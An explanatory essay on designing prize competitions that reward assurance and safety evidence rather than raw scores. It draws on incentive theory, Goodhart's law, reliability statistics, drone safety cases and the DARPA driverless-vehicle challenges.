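# Designing public challenge competitions to reward assurance rather than raw performance

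## What a challenge competition is and what assurance means

A challenge competition is a public contest with published rules and a prize, which a sponsor such as a government, foundation or company runs to get a stated technical problem solved. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018) traces the practice back to at least the eighteenth century. It distinguishes these prizes, offered for a goal nobody has yet reached, from prizes such as the Nobel, which honour work already done. A familiar modern example is the 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* records that no vehicle finished and the $1 million prize went unclaimed.

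In the United States, the practice spread after a 2010 law let the head of any federal agency run such contests. Agencies had 7 contests open under that law in fiscal year 2011 and 63 in 2016. The same briefing found little information on how well the contests work.

### How it differs from a grant, a contract and a benchmark

A sponsor with a hard problem can give a research grant, sign a procurement contract or run a challenge competition. With a grant or contract, the sponsor chooses among proposals and pays in instalments as the work proceeds, according to AHRQ's *What Is a Challenge Competition?*, a short guide from a US health research agency. In a challenge, the sponsor generally judges finished work. GSA's *Prize competitions*, guidance from the General Services Administration, adds that only winners receive a prize, so entrants who fail bear their own costs.

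Contracts and challenges also differ in how much the sponsor specifies. A contract usually comes with detailed instructions, while a challenge states fewer requirements and leaves the method open. This suits problems with many possible solutions and attracts people from outside the field. FAI's *Prize Competitions*, a page from the US government's training institute for procurement staff, rules out challenges for routine services and well-understood requirements.

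Leaving the method open makes safety harder to check. A buyer with a contract can send an engineer to inspect the work halfway through and demand a test report, but a contest sponsor mostly sees what entrants hand in at the end of a phase. The sponsor therefore has to put its requirements in the published rules. If the rules don't mention testing, it has few later chances to ask for it.

A standing benchmark resembles a contest, but it is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that anyone can run at any time, often with no prize. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition, unlike a benchmark, as parallel attempts by independent teams within a limited period. The time limit matters because published test questions end up in AI models' training data, and a high score may then reflect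 memory. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a test as leaked once someone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model.

Most of these authors work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts competitions, so they have a stake in the conclusion. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also describes static leaderboards as often susceptible to contamination. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that contests leak too. In one competition to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct answers and forgot to reset the timestamps, so entrants could make their predictions from the file dates. But a contest has a deadline, and organisers can test entries on material created after it. The Konwinski Prize, a contest for AI systems that fix software problems, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on problems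 that programmers reported in the meantime.

### Raw performance and assurance

Raw performance is how well a system does the task in the scored trials, measured by things such as its speed, its wins or the number of tasks it completes. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can examine, that a system will behave acceptably in use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that the word comes from accountancy, and it keeps some of that meaning. An auditor's signature gives outsiders a reason to believe a company's figures without adding to its profits.

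ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, gives a tighter definition of assurance: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property stays within stated limits, under stated conditions, for a stated time, with a stated allowance for uncertainty. "This car is safe" specifies none of these, so an engineer would need a claim such as "For its first five years this car will stop within 50 metres from 80 km/h on wet asphalt, at least 999 times in 1,000".

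The standard also notes, and contest sponsors easily miss, that evidence can be worth paying for even when it doesn't change the best estimate. Suppose two delivery drones each land safely in nine trials out of ten. One team provides its flight logs and a list of every failure it has seen, with the conditions behind each, while the other provides only a video. The estimated success rate is nine in ten for both, so a scoreboard would show a tie, but a hospital deciding whether to fly blood samples over a town would know far more about the drone with the logs.

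Assurance takes three forms that matter for contest design.

Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the builder can check a claim about a system. A seller's claim that a used car was well maintained is more verifiable if the car has a stamped service book, because the buyer can telephone the garages. How thoroughly to check is a separate choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. The highest grades aim to rule out deception as well as honest error, which for the car would mean checking whether somebody forged the stamps.

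Robustness means continuing to behave acceptably under attack, with unusual inputs or in changed conditions. A robust bicycle lock, for example, still opens after a winter of rain and holds when a thief attacks it with a crowbar.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. A driving instructor's car has an extra mirror and brake pedal for this purpose. Neither makes the car faster, and the pedal helps little if the instructor cannot see trouble in time.

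### Why effort follows the score

A team in a contest has limited money, engineers and time. The scoring rule is the formula or procedure that turns results into a rank or a prize, so it determines what the team can gain from each way of using those resources. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) designed the scoring for a DARPA contest between automated software-defence systems. *House Rules*, their account of that work, describes scoring algorithms as "guiding investments of effort". The standard theory of how rewards can misdirect effort comes from economics and is about employees and contractors.

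Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, who pays a fixed sum plus a rate times the measured result. Pay is *w* = *αx* + *β*, where *x* is the measurement (noise included), *α* the rate and *β* the fixed sum. In the main version the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is an hour less for the others. Incentive pay then affects which tasks people attend to as well as how hard they work. The paper's opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and writing to drill the skills in the exam.

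In their starkest result, a builder remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's care and attention to detail. Assume that a job done without care is worthless, even if it finishes on time, and that the builder likes the work enough to put in a certain number of hours for a flat fee. With *α* at zero, the builder does not mind how those hours are divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. With any *α* above zero, the builder spends every hour on finishing on time, and the job is worthless. The best of these contracts is therefore a flat fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

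Suppose a contest team has ten units of effort to split between speed and testing, and the rules award one point for each unit spent on speed and none for testing. The vehicle's value to the sponsor is the speed units multiplied by the testing units, so an even split is worth the most (5 × 5 = 25) and a fast, untested vehicle is worth nothing. Under the assumptions used for the builder, any reward for points leads the team to put all ten units into speed, which reduces the vehicle's value to zero.

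That is too pessimistic about most engineers, who have their own reasons to test, such as pride or the fear of a crash in front of cameras. Suppose, then, that the team values its first unit of testing at 5, the next at 4, then 3, 2 and 1, and anything beyond that at nothing. The team puts each unit of effort where the return is higher.

| Reward per point of speed | Units on speed (the score) | Units on testing | Value to the sponsor |
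|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises with every increase in the reward, and the value to the sponsor falls. Nobody cheats, and the clock is accurate throughout.

If the sponsor could also measure testing, and paid 5.5 per unit for it alongside the reward of 6 for speed, the team would return to the even split. But useful testing is hard to measure. A sponsor who pays for hours of testing may get a thousand hours in an empty car park, which would reveal few faults.

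Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss several remedies. The principal can weaken the incentive, or monitor the neglected quality, as factories that pay by the piece often do. The principal can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Weakening the incentive is of limited use to a contest sponsor, because a prize that ignores results is in effect a grant. Monitoring and splitting the work are more promising. A sponsor can demand evidence of testing, or reward a separate red team (people or programs that try to make the system fail).

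The result also depends on how far the tasks really compete. In a more general version of the model, the best rate of pay for the measured task rises and falls with the quantity

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. The best rate falls, possibly below zero, if the tasks compete (*C*₁₂ is positive), and rises if work on one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative).

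A speed prize for driverless vehicles probably encourages some kinds of testing and discourages others. A team that never tests is unlikely to finish, so the prize gives teams a reason to test for the conditions they will meet on the course. If the course has no children, though, preparing for a child who steps into the road takes time that a team could spend making its vehicle faster.

The theory may not fully carry over to contests. The model assumes pay that rises steadily with results, while contests usually pay by rank, and the paper's field evidence comes from employment. For instance, electronics firms tended to keep salespeople on staff where individual sales were hard to measure, which fits the model but doesn't test it on prizes. Still, the core mechanism needs only limited effort and a score that leaves something out, and contests have both.

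### How Goodhart's law differs

This problem overlaps with Goodhart's law, and people often call it that, but the two need different remedies. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as optimisation causing a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

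In the ten-unit example, the measure of speed remains accurate, and the loss is in testing, which nobody measured. Goodhart's law is about the measure itself becoming unreliable, which can happen without any shift of effort. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best, even when no candidate has done anything to become taller.

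Selecting on an imperfect score also selects on luck, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Contests are exposed to this problem because they single out the top of the ranking. If scores are the sum of ability and luck, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an entrant who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above in ability. That may be tolerable, since the top scorer still has the highest expected ability. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it is no longer tolerable if large errors are common enough. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the very highest scores. A bug in the scoring software that gives a few entries enormous totals could have this effect.

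There are three other variants. In the extremal one, very high scores come from conditions in which the old link between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal one, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks the link. In the adversarial one, somebody else with different aims tries to influence the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. This is gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not advance the contest's purpose.

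The two problems need different fixes. If luck or gaming has distorted the score, the designer can run more trials, close the loophole or use a held-out test, which the organisers keep secret until scoring. None of these would restore the missing testing in the ten-unit example, because a more accurate clock still measures only speed. There, the competition has to reward the testing itself. A sponsor can have both problems at once. If fast vehicles used to come from careful teams, speed was a fair sign of care, but it stops being one when teams cut testing to go faster.

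### A capable system and grounds for trusting one

A competition's ranking is mainly evidence of how capable the systems are, which is a separate question from whether there are grounds for trusting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim about it is true. A leaderboard is an evaluation. Before anyone can verify something about the winner, somebody has to write down a claim, with its limits and conditions. The evidence also has to concern the system that people will actually use, which may have changed since the competition.

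Sponsors have sometimes built part of this into the terms of a prize. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a way to preserve food for its armies, and Nicolas Appert won the money in 1809 by heating food in airtight jars. According to the Congressional Research Service, he had to publish his method to receive the reward, so other people could try it.

In other contests the organisers did the extra work themselves. Sculley and colleagues report that entrants in the OpenVaccine challenge took four weeks to achieve a 25% improvement in predicting how fast mRNA vaccines degrade. The hosts then tested the winning methods on RNA sequences much longer than any in the competition's data. The 25% improvement showed capability, and the hosts' test gave a vaccine developer some reason to rely on the predictions outside the contest.

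## Deciding what a contest can show

A sponsor can begin by writing down the claim it hopes to publish about the winner, then asking whether any contest it can afford would support it. One vehicle crossing a desert once in front of witnesses is enough to show that a driverless vehicle can cross that desert, but showing that the vehicle crashes less often than a human driver requires far more driving than a race provides.

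### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a delivery drone lands safely in all *n* of its trials. It may still have some failure rate *p* that luck has hidden. If the trials are independent and *p* is the same in each, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

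*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 15% after 20 trials, 1% after 300, and 0.03% after 10,000. To support a claim that a car stops in time at least 999 times in 1,000, its maker would need about 3,000 test stops without a failure. If one stop fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the maker would need about 4,700 stops in total.

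A winner's clean run is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies, because picking a winner also selects for luck. Suppose 40 teams enter and each team's drone fails in 15% of landings. Each team has about a 4% chance of 20 clean landings, so there is a 79% chance that at least one team achieves them. The organisers can test the winner again on fresh trials, where the rule of three applies unchanged. Otherwise they need a higher upper bound on the failure rate, which for 40 entrants is about 6.7/*n*.

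### Rare disasters

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

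That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a developer could show that its vehicles match that rate with under 2 million crash-free miles.

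A race falls far short of even that figure. By the rule of three, a vehicle that completed the roughly 60 miles of DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge without a failure would have shown only that it fails less than once every 20 miles. Human drivers go about 526,000 miles between reported crashes.

The best evidence on driverless cars now comes from commercial service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 4.5 million times the length of that race. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo made these calculations itself, but it based them on crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often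 than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference from human drivers in fatal crashes alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have about a one in twenty chance of causing none.

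Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

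One possible shortcut is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the program's trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

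Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. A contest run in simulation might exploit this, provided the organisers can also check each answer that fast.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for some period without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. So on the evidence of the race alone, a vehicle that has just finished 60 miles without failing has a 50% chance of doing so for 60 more. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels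 of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

### Who chooses the trials

The rule of three gives a failure rate for the conditions of the trials. That rate applies to real use only if the trials are a fair sample of that use. Organisers rarely choose them that way, because they need a site they can close to the public and an event that fits into a few days.

Suppose a drone makes 300 clean flights in calm air, but one in ten real deliveries takes place in strong wind. The 1% bound on the failure rate applies only to calm air. The contest didn't test the drone in strong wind, so every windy delivery could fail, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. More flights in calm air wouldn't show how the drone handles wind. Similarly, if the sponsor wants to know how a vehicle copes with unfamiliar roads, twenty laps of one circuit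 are closer to one trial than to twenty.

Waymo's record is a better sample because passengers choose the trips. But it covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also combines miles from successive software versions, whereas a contest sponsor usually wants a claim about one version.

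An average can also hide a weak spot. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Phil Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that such concentrations of risk matter in their own right, for instance when a technology moves risk from one group to another.

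Organisers can better estimate how often entries would fail in ordinary use by drawing trials at random from a record of real work, such as a year of a hospital's delivery requests. If they test mostly hard cases instead, they can still learn where entries fail, but they cannot estimate that rate without knowing how common the hard cases are.

The simple calculation is useful even when its assumptions are false. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that a claim is certainly too optimistic if it fails even in the best case, where nothing changes between test and use. A sponsor can check the claim it hopes to make in this way before spending any money.

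### When someone wants the system to fail

Butler and Finelli's model assumes that inputs arrive at random, each with the same small chance of triggering a fault, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose an electronic lock has a fault that opens it for one wrong code in a billion. Testing ten thousand random codes would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the fault, and after a clean test the organisers would put the failure rate below 0.03%. Someone who found the fault by reading the software could still open the lock every time.

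The failure rate under attack depends on how skilled the attackers are, what they can see and how long they keep trying. A sponsor has to include these conditions in the claim, such as "Ten experienced testers with the source code and 200 hours each failed to open this lock." To support that claim, the sponsor has to pay for a sustained attack on the finished entries. Finding no failures is weak evidence if the attackers had little time or skill, however many inputs they tried.

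### Safety cases as contest entries

Judges can examine the argument for a claim that trials cannot settle. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Waymo's safety case for its driving system describes the system, the test methods and the results.

The UAV Challenge, an Australian drone contest, required safety cases in 2016. In its Medical Express event, an aircraft had to land near a patient called Outback Joe at a remote site and bring back a blood sample. The organisers set detailed requirements for a flight termination system, which had to end the flight if the aircraft crossed a set boundary, a critical function failed or the judges ordered it. Beyond requirements like these, each team had to convince a technical committee that it had identified the risks and prepared for them. The safety case had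 to cover collisions with other aircraft and harm to people, property, livestock and crops on the ground. The committee could exclude a team with an unsatisfactory case.

Teams also had to document five hours of autonomous flight. Even with no failures in that time, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above 0.6 an hour, so the flight log alone was not enough evidence that an aircraft was safe. The termination system could contribute much more, because it limits the harm when something else fails.

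The organisers asked each team to work out how far its aircraft could travel beyond the boundary after termination. An aircraft flying level at 30 metres per second and 100 metres up would take about 4.5 seconds to fall and cover at most 135 metres in that time. A judge can check the arithmetic in a minute, but should ask for evidence that the aircraft would fall rather than glide, because the result depends on that assumption.

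The safety case earned no points. It was part of a gate, a minimum standard that teams had to meet before competing, so nobody could make up for a bad one by flying well. Safety earned a few points elsewhere, with 4 for risk assessment and management in an earlier technical report and 5 for the team's approach to safety in an interview, compared with 150 for the mission. In the report, writing, presentation and video quality were together worth 6 points, more than the handling of risk. This could have affected who qualified, because the report score decided that if more than 20 teams passed the gates.

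The committee could also send a report back. For Medical Express 2016, it passed 10 of the 25 technical reports, rejected 2 and gave 13 teams two weeks to improve and resubmit theirs (UAV Challenge, *Deliverable 2 decisions for Medical Express 2016*, 2016). Ten teams were at the event, and eight had passed physical inspection by the first evening (UAV Challenge, *Day 1 of Medical Express 2016*, 2016). For the 2018 contest, the committee turned away three teams at the safety-case stage and passed 13 (UAV Challenge, *Deliverable 3 decisions for Medical Express 2018*, 2018), and eleven teams flew (CSIRO, *2018 UAV Challenge*). These counts show that a contest small enough for volunteers to run can screen teams this way, but not whether the screening prevented any accidents.

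Student contests use lighter versions. The University UAS Challenge (2014) in Britain scheduled written design reviews months before the flying. In the United States, UAS4STEM gives teams up to 20 minutes to "substantiate, with data" their plans for a safe mission, and scores the presentation.

Judges could mark a full safety case one hazard at a time. For each hazard, they would write down the team's claim, find the evidence for it and check that the evidence comes from the version of the system that will compete. The UAV Challenge organisers required teams to fly the same aircraft that the inspectors had examined. A team that had logged its flight hours on a different system had to argue that those hours were still relevant, and normally had to log at least one hour on the new system.

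The judges would then choose a few pieces of evidence at random, ask for the original logs, and search for hazards the team had missed. They should deduct more for a hazard that a team left out than for a weakness it admitted, or teams will learn to leave weaknesses out. An unsupported claim about a hazard that could kill someone should fail the entry, whatever its total score.

### Matching evidence to the claim

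A certificate is evidence submitted with an answer, such as a mathematical proof, that an independent program can check. It can show that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. However, the property must be stated precisely, and the result applies to the real system only as far as the mathematical description matches it.

| Claim about the winner | Are scored trials enough? | Evidence to require |
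|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | Yes | One witnessed success |
| It does the task better than the other entries | Yes, with enough trials to rule out luck | The same unseen trials for every entry |
| It fails less than once in 100 uses | Yes, if the trials are a fair sample of use | About 300 fresh trials without a failure |
| It fails less than once in a million hours | No | A safety case, with certificates for the parts that allow them |
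| It never breaks a precisely stated rule | No | A certificate |
| It withstands deliberate attack | No | A sustained attack by people with stated skill, access and time |
| Its builders have found the main hazards and prepared for them | No | A safety case that judges inspect and question |

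## Making safety count in a race: the driverless vehicle challenges

A race sponsor can make safety count by requiring vehicles to pass a safety check before the start, adding time penalties for safety violations, or making safety part of the ranking. For instance, it could rank vehicles by violations first and use time only to break ties.

How the rules score safety can change the winner. Suppose one vehicle finishes a course in 240 minutes with three traffic violations, and another takes 250 minutes with none. If both passed the safety gate and only time counts afterwards, the faster vehicle wins. It still wins, by 249 minutes to 250, if each violation adds three minutes, but it loses if each adds four. If the rules rank vehicles by violations first and time second, it also loses.

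### The desert races

DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a desert race held in 2004, offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles in under ten hours. The best of the 15 starters got about 7 miles, so there were no finishing times to rank. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held a second race over 132 miles in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle.

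DARPA addressed safety in the 2005 race mainly by screening entrants. Its report to Congress on the prize (DARPA, 2006) describes how it narrowed 195 applicants to 23 starters. Staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams to see each vehicle drive a 200-metre course, and invited 43 teams to a qualifying event. The driving tests measured whether a vehicle stayed on the course and avoided obstacles at a reasonable speed. Teams that did well in these tests also tended to do well in the race, which DARPA took as proof that its screening worked. This is good evidence that the screening picked capable vehicles, but it can't show whether the screening kept out dangerous ones.

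DARPA supplied much of the protection on race day. It gave each team a radio-controlled emergency stop, and a crew in a pickup truck followed every vehicle, ready to use it. The event needed more than 200 staff in its final two weeks and cost about $7.8 million on top of the prize.

After the gate, only time counted. DARPA set speed limits of 10 to 40 mph along the route, so no team could win just by driving as fast as possible. A vehicle driving at those limits would have needed about six hours. Teams gained time by building software that rarely slowed unnecessarily or got stuck. In many places, a vehicle that strayed from the centre of the route soon sank into soft sand. The rule therefore rewarded reliable steering and good judgement of terrain, which a safe vehicle also needs.

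The race did not reward teams for dealing with other road users. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) point out in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that the course had no moving obstacles. Teams could ignore right of way and whether a car ahead was about to pull out. DARPA acknowledged in its report that driving safely close to people in towns was still an unsolved problem.

### Getting into the city race

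DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, tested driving in traffic. In its announcement, DARPA (2006) called safe operation in traffic essential to military plans for driverless supply vehicles. Entrants had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours around a disused air base in California, obeying the state's traffic law among other robots and human-driven cars.

Of the 89 teams that registered, 53 passed the first gate. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes this gate as a technical paper that had to explain credibly how the team would build a safe and capable vehicle. DARPA staff then visited the teams to watch their vehicles pass stopped cars and behave properly at junctions. DARPA invited 35 teams to an eight-day qualifying event and chose 11 for the final. It could read 89 papers, but it kept the tests that needed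 a closed course and hired drivers for the teams most likely to pass them.

The qualifying event had three courses. On one, the driverless vehicles had to merge into traffic and turn across it. Another tested lane keeping and parking, and the last had four-way junctions and unexpected road blocks. According to DARPA's archived page for the race, the traffic drivers sounded their horns to alert officials to robots that were driving aggressively. Over eight days, the robots hit one traffic car.

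Each vehicle also needed an emergency stop. *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Stone, Beeson and colleagues, 2007) describes the one on an entry from Austin, Texas. An electromagnet held the brake off against the pull of springs. If the current was cut or the vehicle lost power, the springs applied the brake in full, with no software involved. An inspector can verify such a device by cutting its power, which is much easier than verifying the driving software.

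In the final, a chase car followed each driverless vehicle, and the chase car's driver could pause the vehicle by radio or shut off its engine. Six of the 11 vehicles finished, three of them without human intervention.

### Violations on the clock

About 150 officials judged the event against the California Driver Handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge*. Observers on the ground reported incidents, and an aircraft filmed the event from above so that officials could replay the incidents that night.

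Teams knew in advance what the officials would look for. Nuit Blanche's blog post *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the headings of DARPA's evaluation criteria, which include collisions, stop lines, speed limits, staying in lane and excess delay. Because delay counted, a team couldn't do well with a vehicle that crept around the course. Oren's eyewitness account, *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, cites staff radio reports that officials had removed two of the most hesitant vehicles for going too slowly and impeding traffic.

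Such a rule is awkward for a cautious team. The Austin engineers preferred false detections to missed obstacles. They accepted that false detections might reduce performance, and under DARPA's criteria each unnecessary stop also risked a fault for delay. Their vehicle was not among the 11 finalists, though this may have been unrelated to its caution.

*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, a joint paper by two of the finalist teams (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues), reports that officials converted violations into time penalties. The officials corrected each vehicle's time for its start and for stoppages, added the penalties, and ranked the vehicles by the total. The method wasn't new, since under an early version of DARPA's *Rules* for 2004 the prize was to go to the best "corrected time". DARPA (2014) described the 2007 result as based on points for time and for following the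 driving rules, which is probably a loose description of the same total.

Teams did not know how much each violation would count against them. Sofge (2007), in *Carnegie Mellon and GM's Boss Wins DARPA Urban Challenge*, complained that the process was secretive and "unabashedly subjective". DARPA posted no list of penalties and reserved the right to change their weights after the race, on the grounds that nobody had held such a contest before.

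DARPA had some reason to withhold the penalties. It could not know beforehand which violations would be common, and teams can use published penalties to work out which violations are worth committing. During the race, Oren overheard a member of the Carnegie Mellon team, whose vehicle Boss went on to win, say something like "let them hit us for aggressiveness, just turn it up". A team would say that if it expected to gain more minutes than it lost. One half-heard remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that withholding the penalties doesn't stop teams from making this calculation.

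Secrecy also causes problems. Teams that don't know the weights can't tell how much effort each kind of safe behaviour deserves, and the losers can't check the result. An organiser who sets the weights after seeing the results could also use them to choose the winner. A sponsor in DARPA's position could fix the weights before the race, leave a copy with an outsider, and publish them afterwards with every penalty. It would still need the power to remove a vehicle, because some behaviour is too dangerous for a time penalty. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, said that a large truck called TerraMax "was about ready to knock the building down", so officials pulled it from the race.

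The weights probably didn't decide first place. None of the leading vehicles committed a major violation, by Oren's account, and Boss won by about 20 minutes. The weights' effect on fourth place is harder to assess. MIT's Talos finished fourth after two collisions with other robots, and outsiders could not tell how much those collisions had counted against it.

### Who crossed the line first

DARPA has published two versions of the finish. On its archived page, Stanford's Junior crossed the line first at 1:43 pm and Boss followed a minute later. On its current page, Boss crossed first at 1:43 pm and Junior followed 19 minutes later.

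Junior could reach the finish line first and still have the slower time because the vehicles set off one by one and Boss left late. Koshzow, writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that Boss was still at the start nearly half an hour after its scheduled time because a giant screen was jamming its GPS. If Junior finished one minute before Boss but took 19 minutes longer, it must have started about 20 minutes earlier, leaving aside any pauses.

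Other evidence supports the archived version. Oren, who was there, saw Junior finish first. He gives an average course length of 55 miles and average speeds of about 14 mph for Boss and 13 mph for Junior. Those figures imply driving times of roughly 236 and 254 minutes, a difference of 18 minutes. Whoever wrote the current page seems to have mistaken this difference for the gap at the finish line. A sponsor can avoid such confusion by publishing each vehicle's start time, finish time, stoppages and penalties.

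### The collision between MIT and Cornell

About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's Skynet stopped in the road. Talos came up behind it, took it for a stationary object and pulled out to pass. As Talos moved back into the lane, Skynet drove forward and the two vehicles touched at low speed, causing only minor scrapes. According to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), Tether said after the awards that race officials had not determined who was at fault.

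The two teams then pooled their logs to find out what had happened. Fletcher and colleagues trace the collision to three factors in the designs of both vehicles. The vehicles had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, so they detected phantom obstacles and missed slow-moving cars. They also failed to anticipate what the other vehicle would do. Finally, their route planning gave too much weight to staying in lane relative to keeping clear of other vehicles.

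The failure to detect slow cars came partly from a reasonable engineering choice. MIT's engineers first had their software label all roughly car-sized objects as cars, but this produced many false alarms on cluttered streets. They switched to detecting whether an object was moving, which was much easier. But stationary objects sometimes appeared to move as Talos drove past them, so the engineers set a threshold of 3 metres per second, or nearly 7 mph. The laser system treated anything slower as a fixed obstacle, including a car that was just setting off.

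The same weakness contributed to other incidents. An hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with a slowly approaching car, Caroline, after mistaking it for a stationary obstacle. Later it turned across the path of the University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben, which it also treated as a "creeping" fixed obstacle. An official scoring each incident separately might have seen three unrelated events, because connecting them required the logs.

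The paper lists two collisions and five near misses between robots. Officials paused the robots in three of the near misses, and one of those pauses stopped Ben in time to prevent a collision. Counting only collisions therefore makes the vehicles look safer than they were, so a sponsor should record every intervention too. The sponsor also needs to define a collision, since Urmson and colleagues report only one between vehicles.

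MIT released all the software and race logs from Talos, its driverless vehicle. Sponsors of other competitions could require teams to do the same as a condition of the prize money, and could also require a joint review of any collision.

Talos was also robust in a way that the race never tested. John Leonard, who led the MIT team, told MIT Technology Review that his engineers had expected little access to GPS, which is unreliable among tall buildings and which an enemy can jam. They built Talos to rely mainly on lasers, radar and cameras. The winning teams instead loaded a trail of GPS points into their vehicles once they knew the course, which DARPA allowed. An army would value a vehicle that can manage without GPS, and DARPA could have rewarded that ability by blocking the signal for part of the course, as it had done with a 100-foot tunnel at the 2005 qualifying event.

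### How Boss handled faults

Boss's builders assumed that their software would contain bugs and that other vehicles would break the rules, so they wrote a recovery system to keep Boss moving. Urmson and colleagues call the resulting robustness "a key element of winning".

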